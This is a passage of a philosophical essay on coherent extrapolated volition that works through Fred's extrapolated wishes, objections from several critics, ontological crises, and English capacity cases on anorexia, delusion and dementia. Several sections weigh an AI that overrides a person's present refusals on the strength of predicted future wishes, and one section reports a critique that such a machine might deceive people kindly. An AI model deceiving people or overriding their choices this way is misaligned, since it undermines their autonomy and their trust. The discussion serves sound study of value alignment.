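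Extrapolating what a person would want if they "thought faster" gives them more thinking but no new facts. Fred plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought he would prefer a method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also counts thinking smarter, as long as the machine only gives more computing power to the kinds of thinking Fred already does. Fred's wish for the banana justifies the extra week, but it is harder to say what justifies extra thought that removes the wish itself. In an example from Arbital, someone wants revenge on the Capulet family but would change their mind after a long talk, which they never asked for, about what revenge does to civilisations.

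Under the condition "were more the people we wished we were", the extrapolation changes Fred's character because he wishes he were different. A change like this can affect hundreds of other decisions. Yudkowsky imagines someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City, but would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

The phrase "had grown up farther together" requires the machine to simulate Fred's dealings with other people too. Yudkowsky doesn't want to know who Fred would become if he made all his decisions alone in a padded cell. He includes other people partly because real people influence each other and partly because some of that influence makes them kinder. The machine may leave out influences that humanity's volition judges not worth including, such as the most appealing trash-talk television. Fred's authority is weakest in this part of the extrapolation, because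 the people around him are changing too, and what they become will affect what he wants.

Under the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", the machine must find out whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition before it works out what that volition wants. If he regards a craving as an affliction, the machine should leave it out. In principle, this makes Fred the judge of all the earlier changes. But the machine has to consult some version of Fred, and the programmers choose the first one. Yudkowsky admits that their choice may make a huge difference. A further clause allows the result to rewrite or replace the dynamic, which could repair a bad start if the first version worked well enough to reveal the problem.

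The machine carries out these steps for everyone and acts only where the results agree. It takes into account how strong and clear each preference is, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused preference of 60%. According to Arbital, nearly everyone would probably agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips, but they probably wouldn't agree on pizza toppings. The machine should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips but not interfere with their choice of toppings.

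### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, including spread and muddle. Spread is the range of answers the machine can't narrow down. Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, because the answer depends on chance events, on facts the machine lacks, or on a calculation too long to finish. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred wouldn't want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't.

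Distance is how hard it would be to explain Fred's volition to him. His actual decisions are at zero distance, and the three ropes and the teddy bear are at short distance. A wish to give up bananas is at medium distance if he would form it only after years of education. A remote successor's passion for cheesecake is at long distance because today's Fred couldn't understand it at all.

The three measures can vary separately. The machine might be almost certain about the cheesecake (little spread) while Fred finds it incomprehensible. It might also be unable to predict whether Fred will want a banana in an hour, even though either answer would make perfect sense to him.

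More knowledge can sometimes resolve confused preferences, but the result may depend on how it is taught. Arbital describes a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One could work out what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer varied wildly with the wording of the lesson, Arbital suggests simpler help, such as letting them pick from all three toppings at once. This is a sensible response to the problem Velleman found in Brandt's therapy, where the way facts are presented influences what the person desires. It also suggests a general test, in which a simulator teaches the same facts in several ways and distrusts any wish that appears after only one of them.

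### Fred and Steve

The clause about the people we wish we were gets its longest example from a murder. Fred has decided to kill Steve. When someone asks why, he says that Steve hurts other people and needs to be stopped. The machine can look inside Fred's mind, and Yudkowsky has it go through the following steps:

1. It finds that Fred believes hatred is never an acceptable reason to kill. He also hopes to grow one day into a celestial being of pure energy who won't hate anyone.
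2. It simulates his further growth. Fred learns that celestial beings are a myth, but his wish to be free of hatred becomes stronger.
3. It looks at the history of his decision and discovers that he wants to kill Steve because he hates him. He made up the rest to justify it.
4. It reduces the hatred in the simulation. Fred then rejects the murder and is horrified at his earlier self.

The machine concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include killing Steve. It has dropped two of his beliefs, one about celestial beings and the other about his own motives. The second resembles a case in Arbital, where someone campaigns against green shoes and thinks they do it out of kindness. They then see a printout of their emotions and find a good deal of bitterness toward the people who wear them. Correcting Fred's beliefs doesn't settle whether somebody should stop Steve. Steve may really hurt people,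 and Fred might still want him stopped even without hating him.

The machine keeps Fred's aspiration to stop hating, although he first held it as part of a myth, because in this story he still holds it after learning that the myth is false. If he had wanted to become a celestial being mainly because they live forever, and regarded their lack of hatred as a minor detail, he might have no wish to hate less once he learned the truth. His belief that hatred is a bad reason to kill would still count against the murder, but it would give the machine less authority to change his feelings.

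Yudkowsky places the result at medium distance. Fred sincerely believes his stated reason, so he wouldn't agree if someone just told him about his hatred. He would need a long period of growth before it seemed obvious. Yudkowsky adds that if people routinely modified their own minds, we would probably see Fred's later regret as no different from his regret over the wrong box, and call the distance short. Distance therefore depends on what a person is used to as well as what he values.

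A harder question is why Fred's ideal should overrule his hatred and not the other way round. Arbital acknowledges that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. A different Fred might believe that mercy is weakness and hope to become pitiless, but be held back by his fondness for Steve. By the same steps, the machine would reduce that fondness and find that Fred wants Steve dead. Programmers could prevent this by having the machine extrapolate compassion and leave out hatred, but Yudkowsky argues that their preference for compassion itself came from human minds, and he wants the machine to find it there. He guesses that most people wish to be kinder, though he calls his evidence for this worthless.

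If Fred's volition did include the murder, Steve's would oppose it, and so, presumably, would most other people's. Whether their opposition would prevent the murder depends on how the machine combines everyone's volitions. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepted an objection from Thomas Cederborg to one method, in which people bargain over the future and a random person becomes dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose 1% of people would put everyone else in a hell worth −100 to them, while the other 99% would create a heaven worth 1. Choosing a dictator at random is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the 99%. That is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the malicious 1% could demand the whole future in return for creating no hell.

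### Vetoes, silence and the Last Judge

Fred is less able to check a more distant extrapolation, so Yudkowsky lets a distant self stop things more easily than start them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's remote successors will attach huge value to cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to encourage people today to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

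The asymmetry between vetoes and commands makes sense because a veto usually leaves more options open. If there are a hundred possible futures, forbidding one leaves ninety-nine, and commanding one leaves only that one. But some vetoes would disrupt almost everyone's life. Yudkowsky lists sending children to school and buying mass-manufactured tools among the practices that might horrify our wiser selves. If an AI banned either, people would want to know why.

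Yudkowsky reconsidered these rules two days after writing them. He decided that they suited a world people might like to live in better than they suited the first version of the machine. He would include them in that version only if they didn't make it too hard for humanity to agree on better rules.

In Yudkowsky's proposal, when spread and muddle become too great, the young AI must leave the problem open rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. "Humanity doesn't want anything coherent" is a permissible answer, and the programmers may not force a different one. They may try another reasonable definition of "want", but choosing among the results also lets them steer the outcome, so Yudkowsky would allow them about three tries. Picking one result out of three gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, while picking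 one out of sixteen would give them 4.

As a last check, the programmers could appoint a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no, but can't ask for amendments ("Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not"). Yudkowsky wasn't sure that the machine would need such a judge, and he saw a danger that the judge would reject a good future out of shock, since he expects any good future to contain something that would shock us. An American of 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have been glad that slavery was gone, but even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people, and some might have wondered whether abolition had been a mistake.

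A correct extrapolation and a corrupted one would both shock us, so the judge has to tell them apart. For example, the machine might extrapolate infants according to their wishes at six months, which may not include growing into adults. The judge would then have to weigh weeping parents against wise-sounding philosophy. Yudkowsky doubts he would get ten such questions right. Educating the judge first might help, but this would be the same kind of crash course that Fred needs, and someone would have to check it too.

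Arbital is more cautious about when to try this. It recommends giving the first advanced AI a limited task and saving coherent extrapolated volition for a later AI whose builders have good reason to trust their ability to give it complicated goals.

### Going further than a friend

Yudkowsky's rule is that friends shouldn't go beyond what Fred would readily accept, because people are bad at prediction and like to interfere. A machine that predicted Fred accurately and had no urge to run his life might therefore seem entitled to go further.

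The murder is a poor test of this, because a neighbour may stop Fred from killing Steve whatever Fred's volition is. Suppose instead that the machine is almost certain that Fred, after ten years of study, would be glad to have given up guarding his grandfather's box. Today he has heard the argument and still disagrees. The prediction shows that ten years of study would change his mind, but not that good arguments would be what changed it, or that his refusal doesn't matter in the meantime. Better prediction therefore removes only one of the objections to interfering with him.

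The machine has a stronger case for refusing to help. If a genie grants Fred's dangerous wish because he ordered it to, and he dies, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between that and murder by bullet. A friend with that much power should refuse too. This argument supports withholding a dangerous favour, but not rearranging Fred's life according to wishes he doesn't yet have.

A friend who disagrees with Fred can also give reasons, and Fred can answer them. Yudkowsky guessed that the machine would harm people by arguing with them or even showing its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. He said that the machine would have no moral authority and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match its conclusions. These limits protect the real Fred from indoctrination by a very persuasive machine. But distance measures how hard it would be to explain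 Fred's volition to him, and the machine wouldn't give him that explanation.

A simulation of Fred detailed enough to predict ten years of his thinking might itself be a person, and the machine would be putting that person through ten years of schooling to learn about Fred. Yudkowsky replies that people imagine each other all the time without creating anyone, and that the machine needs only approximate answers about humanity as a whole. For instance, it might be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing with some proposal. That could be enough for emergency help, but it wouldn't show whether Fred was one of them. Yudkowsky also worries that a ban on sentient simulations would make predictions less accurate and could prevent the machine from predicting what people would decide about which simulations are sentient. The ban would therefore make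 the machine less accurate about individuals, and that accuracy was supposed to let it go further than a friend could.

### The forager who becomes a mathematician

In *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the pseudonymous writer XiXiDu compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who studies Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The scientist wants to know whether a large random grid could end up blank. With a different upbringing, the hunter might have been a vegetarian mathematician who cared about such questions. XiXiDu argues that each set of values is what the man wants in his circumstances, and that there is no set he "really" wants. Learning can also change people's goals as well as help them reach the ones they have. Someone might study rational thinking to become a better hunter and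 end up wanting to eliminate poverty in a distant country. It would be hard to tell how much of this new goal came from the old ones and how much from studying.

One commenter replied that the machine uses the educated forager's judgment of what his earlier self should want, not what he wants for himself. A person who has seen a good film can recommend it without wanting to see it again. Railton made the same distinction with his adviser. The forager, now a mathematician, can therefore want good hunting for his earlier self, though he may still judge hunting by values he picked up at school.

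Another commenter thought XiXiDu had mistaken means for ends. The mathematician may enjoy a puzzle or hope to gain status by publishing the answer, and the hunter wants status too. On this view, education gives the forager new ways to pursue much the same goals. That is plausible for status, but less so for vegetarianism.

Another reply is that the mathematician's interests are distant by Yudkowsky's measure, because the forager would find them baffling, so the machine has little reason to steer him toward mathematics. But the mathematician can still veto, and a vegetarian might well look back on hunting with horror. How well the forager is protected then depends on how heavily his own wishes count against that horror, and Yudkowsky gives no figures for this.

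If XiXiDu is right that circumstances largely determine values, different courses should turn the same forager into very different people. Yudkowsky would call this spread and have the machine leave those choices to the forager. The objection would then show that extrapolation can settle much less than he hoped, but that is a smaller fault than imposing a mathematician's values on a hunter. The danger is that the machine simulates only one course, produces a clear answer, and misses the spread.

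In the same discussion, a commenter imagined a paradise for dogs in which humans had removed the dogs' urge to dominate each other, and thought the dogs probably wouldn't complain afterwards. Someone replied that not complaining afterwards is different from willingly choosing it. Similarly, if the forager's education produced his eventual approval of it, that approval is weak evidence that the teaching was fair.

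### Two assessments from 2026

*Position* argues that developers should hold AI to a minimum standard of factual accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness, whatever people prefer. It says coherent extrapolated volition already requires the first two. A machine can't work out what Fred would want if he "knew more" unless it can tell what is true, and "thought faster" assumes competent reasoning. The paper adds that we can test an AI's accuracy today, while nobody can check an extrapolated volition against anything. This is right for factual questions such as where the diamond is, and it is a good reason to test a machine's factual accuracy before trusting its extrapolations. Such a test is less useful for deciding which moral arguments Fred should hear.

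*Position* disagrees with Yudkowsky about honesty. According to *Position*, if idealised humanity endorsed some kindly deception, Yudkowsky's machine would deceive people. Such deception is a realistic temptation because flattering illusions can help people persist. Exaggerated encouragement may get someone through marathon training, and inflated confidence in a treatment may keep a patient taking it. Fred's myth might help similarly if the hope of becoming a celestial being makes him gentler. *Position* would let a machine choose what to emphasise and when to say it, as an honest doctor does, but would forbid it to tell Fred that celestial beings exist, even if his wiser self would approve.

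This is a clearer safeguard than anything in the 2004 proposal, but it requires developers to commit to a moral rule in advance. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid that, and predicted that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, treat coherent extrapolated volition as a forerunner of their own programme, which would have AI actively help people to flourish. They don't assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. Yudkowsky didn't quite assume this either, since his machine acts only where people agree, and they may not. But he expected extrapolation to reduce disagreement, because some of it rests on factual mistakes or poor reasoning. A contributor to *CEV*, an online discussion of the proposal, expects the clause about the people we wished we were to make agreement harder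 the further the machine extrapolates, because people's ideals differ more than their everyday wants. Both effects seem likely. Fred and a neighbour will agree about the boxes once they have looked inside, but if one hopes to become a being without hatred and the other a great warrior, more growth may make them disagree more.

Laukkonen and colleagues put more weight on consent because they expect many different goals to remain. They distinguish guidance that people authorise, to align their actions with their own higher goals, from goals that others define or enforce for them. Fred could ask a system to help him hate less. Yudkowsky's machine instead infers the request from Fred's beliefs and hopes, and at medium distance Fred might well refuse if asked. Requiring consent would leave Fred free to keep hating Steve, and other people would still have to stop the murder for Steve's sake.

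## People whose values rest on a false belief or an illness

Yudkowsky's machine has to tell Fred's beliefs from his values before it can replace the beliefs and keep the values. In an online discussion of the proposal, Loynd (2007) doubted that a machine could do this for most human goals, because they contain many layers of belief. Suppose a man wants a promotion because he believes it would make his father proud, and he wants his father to be proud because he believes his father's approval shows what he is worth. Either belief may be wrong. Loynd argued that if a machine removes beliefs one by one, it eventually reaches biological drives, which animals also have.

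Loynd supported this with an observation about grief. When someone we love dies, we mourn the experiences, hopes and beliefs that made them who they were, not their particular mixture of drives, since an identical twin might carry on the same genes. Some of those beliefs were mistaken. A machine that replaced their beliefs with its own would lose what we valued in them, unless somebody could say exactly which beliefs to replace. Toy examples like the diamond in the box don't show that anyone can do this in general, though they make it look easy.

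The argument is weaker than it looks, because correcting a person removes only their false beliefs. A mother's love for her children involves many beliefs about them, most of which are true and would stay. People also keep values after losing the beliefs that led to them. The man might discover that his father takes no interest in his career and still want the promotion. Loynd's worry is most serious for someone whose false belief supports nearly everything they care about.

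Loynd was also speaking for another commenter, Roko. When the argument came up again later, a participant in the earlier exchange illustrated it with Gene Ray, who claimed on his website "Time Cube" that four days take place at once in each rotation of the Earth, and that teachers were hiding this from their students. The participant doubted that much of Ray would be left without his delusions, and thought there was no single correct way to extrapolate him. Ray may have wanted to protect students from a lie, to be known as a great discoverer, or just to beat the professors, and without the theory these wishes would lead to quite different lives.

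Someone replied that this was a common-sense prediction about the output of a process that nobody yet has the concepts to specify. The commenter accepted that the prediction was very uncertain. But the same objection applies equally to any promise that Ray would still be recognisable.

The commenter who brought up Time Cube was nevertheless sure of having some values that depend on no belief, though perhaps not everything they would call "my values". On this view, beliefs and values are easier to separate in some people than in others, and a machine could help many people even if it could not help Ray. The discussion also included a comparison with medicine, which has many treatments that work but no unified theory of healing. The comparison seems right as far as it goes, but it means that the people who most need correction may be those for whom correction has no definite result.

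### What lies beneath a value

Loynd's argument ends at biological drives. Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* describes an imaginary agent that tests whether these drives are what a person really wants. The agent has two parts. The "master", which stands for the unconscious mind, wants health, sex, status and power. The "slave", which stands for the conscious mind, controls what the agent does and says. It wants pleasure, dislikes pain, and has whatever other interests the master gives it.

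The master might make the slave obsessed with number theory in order to gain status. The slave then wants to do mathematics for its own sake and can honestly deny caring about status. Later, the slave may suddenly feel that mathematics is a waste of time and go into politics, without knowing that the master has changed the slave's interests.

Wei Dai asked whose preferences a machine should extract from this agent. If it treats the agent as a whole, mathematics is only a means to status, and the result is roughly what Loynd predicted. If it extracts only the slave's preferences, the result depends on the day it does so. It could also compromise between the two, though Wei Dai wasn't sure what would justify that.

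The number theorist's interest doesn't rest on a false belief, so the machine has no underlying error to correct. He doesn't know where the interest came from, but learning this needn't make him give it up. A person can find out that they took up the piano to impress someone and keep playing. One commenter thought the master was really evolution, and described us as slaves whose masters are dead. If that is right, the drives explain why we have our values, but there is nobody whose wishes ought to replace ours.

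### Goals about something that may not exist

Some goals concern things that the simulator's own model of the world leaves out. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) shows how a simple version of this problem arises in machines. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and how those things behave. Suppose a machine's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine then replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, it faces an "ontological crisis", because it can't make plans until it has translated its goal into the new model.

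In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places to stand, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. To translate the goal, de Blanc looks for a function φ that matches each place in the new model with one or more places in the old one and gives each match a probability. If U(r) is the value of an old place r, the value of a new place s is Σ φ(r | s) · U(r), summed over the old places.

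To find φ, a program also looks for a second function that maps old places to new ones. It checks how well each model can stand in for the other. It translates a new place into the old model, predicts what a step to the right would do there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does the same in the other direction and also compares what the agent would see. It adjusts both functions to make the mismatch as small as it can.

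In the best of ten runs, the two ends of the new corridor matched the two ends of the old one, and the new middle place matched the old second and third places with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. For an agent that wanted to stand at the right-hand end, that end therefore keeps its value of 1 and every other place is worth 0, as one would hope. The right answer is less obvious for an agent that wanted to stand in the second place from the left. The same function gives the new second place a value of 1 and the middle place a value of about a half, although the agent never valued being partly in the right place.

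De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states and is impractical for large ones. He also remarked that humans face such crises, and hoped someone would find out how we resolve them.

A widow might have a Mass said every year for her late husband so that his soul will leave purgatory sooner. Catholics believe that purgatory is a state of purification after death and that the prayers of the living can help the souls there. A simulator whose model of the world has no purgatory could treat her goal in several ways.

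It could drop the goal. The simulated widow would stop believing in purgatory, cancel the Mass and spend the money on something else. This would be reasonable if she valued the Mass only as a means, as Fred valued box A, but it would leave her with nothing to do for her husband.

The AI could instead translate the goal into whatever in its own model most resembles the Mass. An annual memorial service in the same church, with the same people, would look almost the same and have almost the same effect on her. But she was paying to help her husband, and nothing in the service corresponds to that. A method like de Blanc's would not reveal this difference, because the probabilities for each new state have to add up to one, so the method always matches the state with something.

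Or the simulator could keep the attitude behind the goal, which might be love for her husband or a sense of duty to him. She might then look after his sister or finish something he had started. She would probably recognise herself in this more easily than in the memorial service. However, the same Mass could express love, piety or guilt, and each would lead her to do something different, so whoever describes the attitude helps to decide what she does next.

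All of this assumes that the simulator is right about purgatory. If it is wrong, dropping the goal deprives her husband of help he needs, and the simulator should instead correct the unbelieving neighbour who thinks her money is wasted. A simulator that isn't certain could keep the goal as "if there is a purgatory, help him". Suppose the Mass loses her 1 unit of value but would be worth 1,000 if the doctrine is true. It is then worth having if the probability of the doctrine is above one in a thousand. This protects her from an overconfident simulator, but the same reasoning would justify any ritual with a large enough promised reward.

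### Patients who know the facts

Doctors often can't leave such questions open, because the patient may die. People with anorexia nervosa restrict their food, sometimes to the point of starvation, and are intensely afraid of gaining weight. If one of them refuses treatment, the doctors have to decide whether she has capacity, meaning the ability to make her own decision about treatment.

The most widely used assessment is an interview called the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, or MacCAT-T. According to *Mental Capacity, Decision-Making and Emotion Dysregulation in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa*, it covers four abilities: understanding, reasoning, appreciation and expressing a choice. Appreciation means recognising that the information applies to oneself. A patient who can explain how starvation damages the heart, but insists that her own heart is exempt, understands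 the danger without appreciating it. The interviewer is supposed to judge how the patient reaches her decision, regardless of what she decides.

For *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa* (2006), Tan, Hope and colleagues gave this test to ten female patients aged 13 to 21, and also interviewed them and eight sets of parents. According to *But I Don't Feel It*, they added the interviews because their clinical work had suggested that the test might not suit such patients. The patients did well on it. According to Grisso and Appelbaum's *Appreciating anorexia* (2006), they typically understood what anorexia was and what it could do to them, had no difficulty processing information about treatment, and didn't usually deny that they were ill.

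*Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa*, describing this interview research, reports that patients may come to value being thin more than life itself. They may feel that the disorder is part of who they are. Some can't choose to recover even though they wish to, and others make the choice but can't act on it. Tan and her co-authors concluded that the disorder may impair competence in ways the usual legal tests don't detect.

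Ten interviews can show that some patients think like this, but not how many. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* describes a larger study by Elzakkers and colleagues, in which clinicians judged that 46 of 70 adult women had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. The MacCAT-T gave similar numbers, 43 and 25. So anorexia doesn't by itself deprive a person of capacity.

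A patient who knows she may die but would still rather be thin is a hard case for any scheme that works by supplying facts, because a simulator could tell her nothing new. Brandt's therapy would have her picture the consequences repeatedly, and if her wish to be thin survived, he would have to call it rational. Yudkowsky's machine would exclude the wish if she regarded it as an affliction, but some patients regard it as part of themselves.

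### AB's case

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain makes them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, "use or weigh" it in deciding, or communicate their decision. An unwise decision alone doesn't prove a lack of capacity. *Problems of Control* notes that the official guidance to the Act gives the example of a person with anorexia who understands the consequences of not eating but may still lack capacity. Courts have described anorexia as a compulsion to refuse treatment, or as a fear of weight gain that overpowers every other thought.

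The Court of Protection, which decides for people who lack capacity, applied this test in 2020 to a woman known as AB. She was 28, had had anorexia since she was 13, and weighed 25.8 kilograms. The only treatment left was tube feeding under physical restraint or sedation. It would have kept her in hospital for at least six months, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Northamptonshire Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust v AB*. AB didn't want it, and said it would be like being punished twice, first by the illness and then by the treatment. Her parents and doctors agreed she should not have it.

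The court still had to decide whether AB had the capacity to refuse treatment. Everyone accepted that she had the capacity to conduct the case and instruct her lawyers. But a psychiatrist, Dr B, told the court that her illness had produced an "overvalued idea", a term that can include beliefs other people don't share. Here it meant her fixation on not gaining weight, which Dr B said overwhelmed her thinking so that she couldn't weigh the information about treatment.

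The judge, Mrs Justice Roberts, agreed. In passages reproduced in *Anorexia* (Butler-Cole, Wenban-Smith and Kohn, 2024), she accepted that AB was entitled to bring her own "values or outlook" to the decision, but thought the fixation went beyond these. AB could use and weigh information about many other parts of her life, but her decisions about food and calories were so "infected and influenced" by the need to avoid gaining weight that she couldn't reason logically about them. The judge didn't think it mattered whether one called this an overvalued idea or a compulsion.

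The judge found that AB lacked capacity, so the court had to decide what was in her best interests. It concluded that she should not be fed by force. This was the outcome AB had asked for, but the court made the decision for her. Gollop (2020), in *An NHS Foundation Trust v AB [2020] EWCOP 40* reports that she died on 23 August 2020, before the courts could schedule a hearing of her application for permission to appeal the capacity finding.

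AB's refusal was close to what a person without anorexia might have decided, because tube feeding would have been traumatic and physically dangerous, and might have killed her. This makes it harder to tell the fixation from her judgment. It doesn't prove that she reached her decision by weighing those dangers, since someone can hold a sound view for a bad reason. Wildman and Christie, who had watched the hearing, asked in *I have reached a clear conclusion that AB lacks capacity to decide* (2020) whether the court had missed an opportunity to recognise that some patients with severe and enduring anorexia can make this decision.

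The same two steps can lead to the opposite result. In 2012 another judge considered E, a 32-year-old woman who had studied medicine and described her life as "pure torment". He too found that she lacked capacity, but he ruled that she should be force-fed because he thought the treatment had some chance of success. In such cases the judge first decides whether the patient can make the decision herself and, if she can't, separately decides what would be best for her. A simulator that corrected a patient's values and then reported what she "really" wanted would combine these two judgments, and nobody could tell which part of the answer had come from her.

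Another case that Butler-Cole and her co-authors collected suggests that being unable to change a choice is a better sign of impairment than having an unusual preference. Ms X had anorexia and was dependent on alcohol, which was destroying her liver. The doctors thought she lacked capacity to decide about her anorexia but could decide about alcohol, because her drinking was "responsive to events" and she seemed to choose when to drink more or less. Both habits were killing her, so the doctors were considering whether anything could change her choices, not merely how dangerous those choices were.

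### The dispute over pathological values

Tan and her co-authors suggested that assessments of capacity might have to consider "pathological values", meaning values that come from the disorder. The philosopher Demian Whiting objected that freedom from such values should not be a condition of capacity. Tan, Stewart and Hope replied in *Decision-Making as a Broader Concept* that they had wanted to provide an empirical basis for discussing what capacity is. Charland (2007), in *Anorexia and the MacCAT-T Test for Mental Competence*, agreed with them that doctors need a notion like pathological values.

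Whiting's side can appeal to what *The ability to value* calls value neutrality, the principle that clinicians shouldn't decide which values are correct. Mountaineers and hunger strikers also rank something above staying alive, and we don't usually treat this as evidence that they can't make decisions. If an assessor calls thinness a pathological value because it is a foolish thing to die for, the assessment depends on the assessor's own values.

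Tan's side can answer that they object to the value's origin, not its content. But this can become circular. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the criticism that assessors sometimes presume incapacity from the diagnosis and don't engage with the patient's reasons. An unhealthy origin is also not enough to discredit a value. If someone became more generous after a serious illness, few people would want a doctor to remove the generosity.

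Some evidence indicates that assessors differ in how they treat such values. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, surveyed 223 physicians who treat eating disorders. The share who thought that patients with anorexia lack the capacity to decide properly was 23% in Japan, 32% in the United Kingdom and 35% in the United States. Physicians who thought this put significantly more weight on pathological values than their colleagues did. The survey suggests that a patient's legal status could depend on who assesses her, though it can't show which group was right.

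*The ability to value* proposes a further criterion, which is whether the person is able to have values, regardless of what those values are. It points out that many patients want very much to be thin and also don't want to die. Such conflict is normal in a hard decision, so it can't show incapacity by itself. But a doctor or a simulator can use it, because one of the patient's own values is a reason against acting on the other.

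A 25-year-old known as Patricia had this sort of conflict. UK Human Rights Blog's *Court of Protection* (2025) describes how a judge ordered in 2023 that nobody should force-feed her, out of respect for her strongly held wishes. By 2025 she was much closer to death. She wanted to live, walk again and travel, but would not gain the weight she needed to do so. A second judge concluded that she had a "complete block" in understanding the connection between eating and living, and lifted the earlier orders so that specialists could decide how to treat her.

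On the judge's account, Patricia resembles Fred, who wanted the diamond but asked for the wrong box. No one has to call her values pathological, because correcting her belief about calories would help her get what she says she wants. But she remained firmly opposed to force-feeding and described earlier attempts as traumatic. That fear came from experience, so teaching her about calories wouldn't remove it.

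FF, whom McKendrick (2025) describes in *Leeds and York Partnership NHS Foundation Trust v FF & Anor*, has even plainer false beliefs. She thinks that food is poison and that staff can pass calories to her through their hands, and she brushes her teeth every hour to get rid of the calories. A simulator could correct these beliefs without any theory of values. But the nurse in charge of her treatment says that FF also feels she is a bad person who deserves no care. If that is why food seems like poison to her, a simulated FF who had learned the truth about calories might find another reason not to eat.

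We need the notion of a pathological value only for the patient who has no such false belief and no wish to live that outweighs her wish to be thin. One could ask what she would think after recovering. Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010), in *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, note evidence that patients can change their minds about compulsory treatment afterwards, which is a good reason to treat a present refusal with some caution. But her later gratitude, like the educated forager's approval of his schooling, would be partly a product of the treatment.

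### When a delusion helps

Patricia would gain a great deal by losing her false belief. Bortolotti (2015), in *Epistemic Benefits of Elaborated and Systematized Delusions in Schizophrenia*, examines delusions whose loss would do more harm. These are complex delusions that draw many parts of a person's life into one story, and she argues that some of them help the person keep learning about the world.

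Her argument depends on a theory of how such delusions develop. The brain constantly predicts what will happen next and signals an error when a prediction fails. Early in a psychosis, it may send these signals when nothing unexpected has happened. Ordinary events then seem full of significance, and the person becomes anxious and can hardly attend to anything else. A delusion explains these events wrongly, but it ends the uncertainty, frees the person's attention and lets everyday learning resume.

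Bortolotti calls a belief "epistemically innocent" if it gives the person a significant epistemic benefit at a particular time and no other belief available to them at that time could have given the same benefit. She compares this to the legal defence of someone who hits a man to stop him from setting off a bomb. The blow is still an injury, but it is the only way to prevent something worse.

Bortolotti thinks the harms of such delusions probably outweigh the benefits. They usually bring distress and isolation, and they distort whatever the person learns afterwards. But losing one can be painful too. In a study by Glenn Roberts, patients with elaborate delusions scored higher on measures of purpose in life than patients in remission, and even higher than trainee Anglican priests. As patients begin to doubt their delusions, their sense that life is meaningful tends to fall.

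One of Bortolotti's examples is Simon, a lawyer whose colleagues threatened him with a malpractice suit. He prayed in front of an open Bible and afterwards found that candle wax had run down and marked certain words. He took the marks as revelations about his special role and drew strength from them. His Baptist friends and family shared his religion, but the wax meant nothing to them. A simulator could therefore correct his belief about the wax without changing his faith. He might still want to serve God, but he would have to face the lawsuit without the confidence he had drawn from the wax.

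The second of Bortolotti's conditions matters most for a simulation. A real person with false error signals may be unable to take any ordinary explanation seriously. A simulator could switch off the signals first, so that the person no longer needed the delusion. Doing so would change how the person experiences the world as well as what they believe, and the calmer person who resulted might not miss the old sense of purpose. Someone like Simon could lose something he valued without anyone noticing.

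### People who might not ask for rescue

Dementia raises a different problem, because it can take away the abilities a person needs to want something better. Yudkowsky mentioned infants and people with Alzheimer's disease or brain damage when explaining why he wouldn't start by extrapolating each individual separately. He suggested that their own extrapolated volitions might lack the "moral and social complexity" to want rescue, at least as most of us understand it. A machine that acted only on a man's own extrapolated volition would then have no reason to restore his memory, even if it could.

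Yudkowsky would therefore take everyone's extrapolated wishes into account. He guessed that most people would favour rescue, but he wasn't sure they would be right. A later civilisation might prefer to let such minds go their own way, or require every mind to reach a certain level of maturity before deciding its own future.

His suggestion assumes that the machine would start from the person as they are now. With Alzheimer's disease, unlike infancy, it could start from an earlier self who had opinions about the future. English law gives that earlier self some authority by letting people refuse particular treatments in advance. Ms X had made a valid advance refusal of treatment for her liver disease. But the earlier self may have dreaded a life that the present one enjoys. A man might once have said that he would rather die than forget his children, and now have forgotten them and spend his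 afternoons happily in the garden. Restoring his old beliefs would also restore his horror at his condition, and he would have to be told that he now enjoys the garden.

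## Inferring beliefs and values from behaviour

A machine would have to find out what the man in the garden used to believe before it could restore those beliefs. Yudkowsky avoids this step in his bleach example by assuming a model in which a person's beliefs and values are already separate. With a real person, a machine would have to infer both, and the most plentiful evidence is the person's behaviour.

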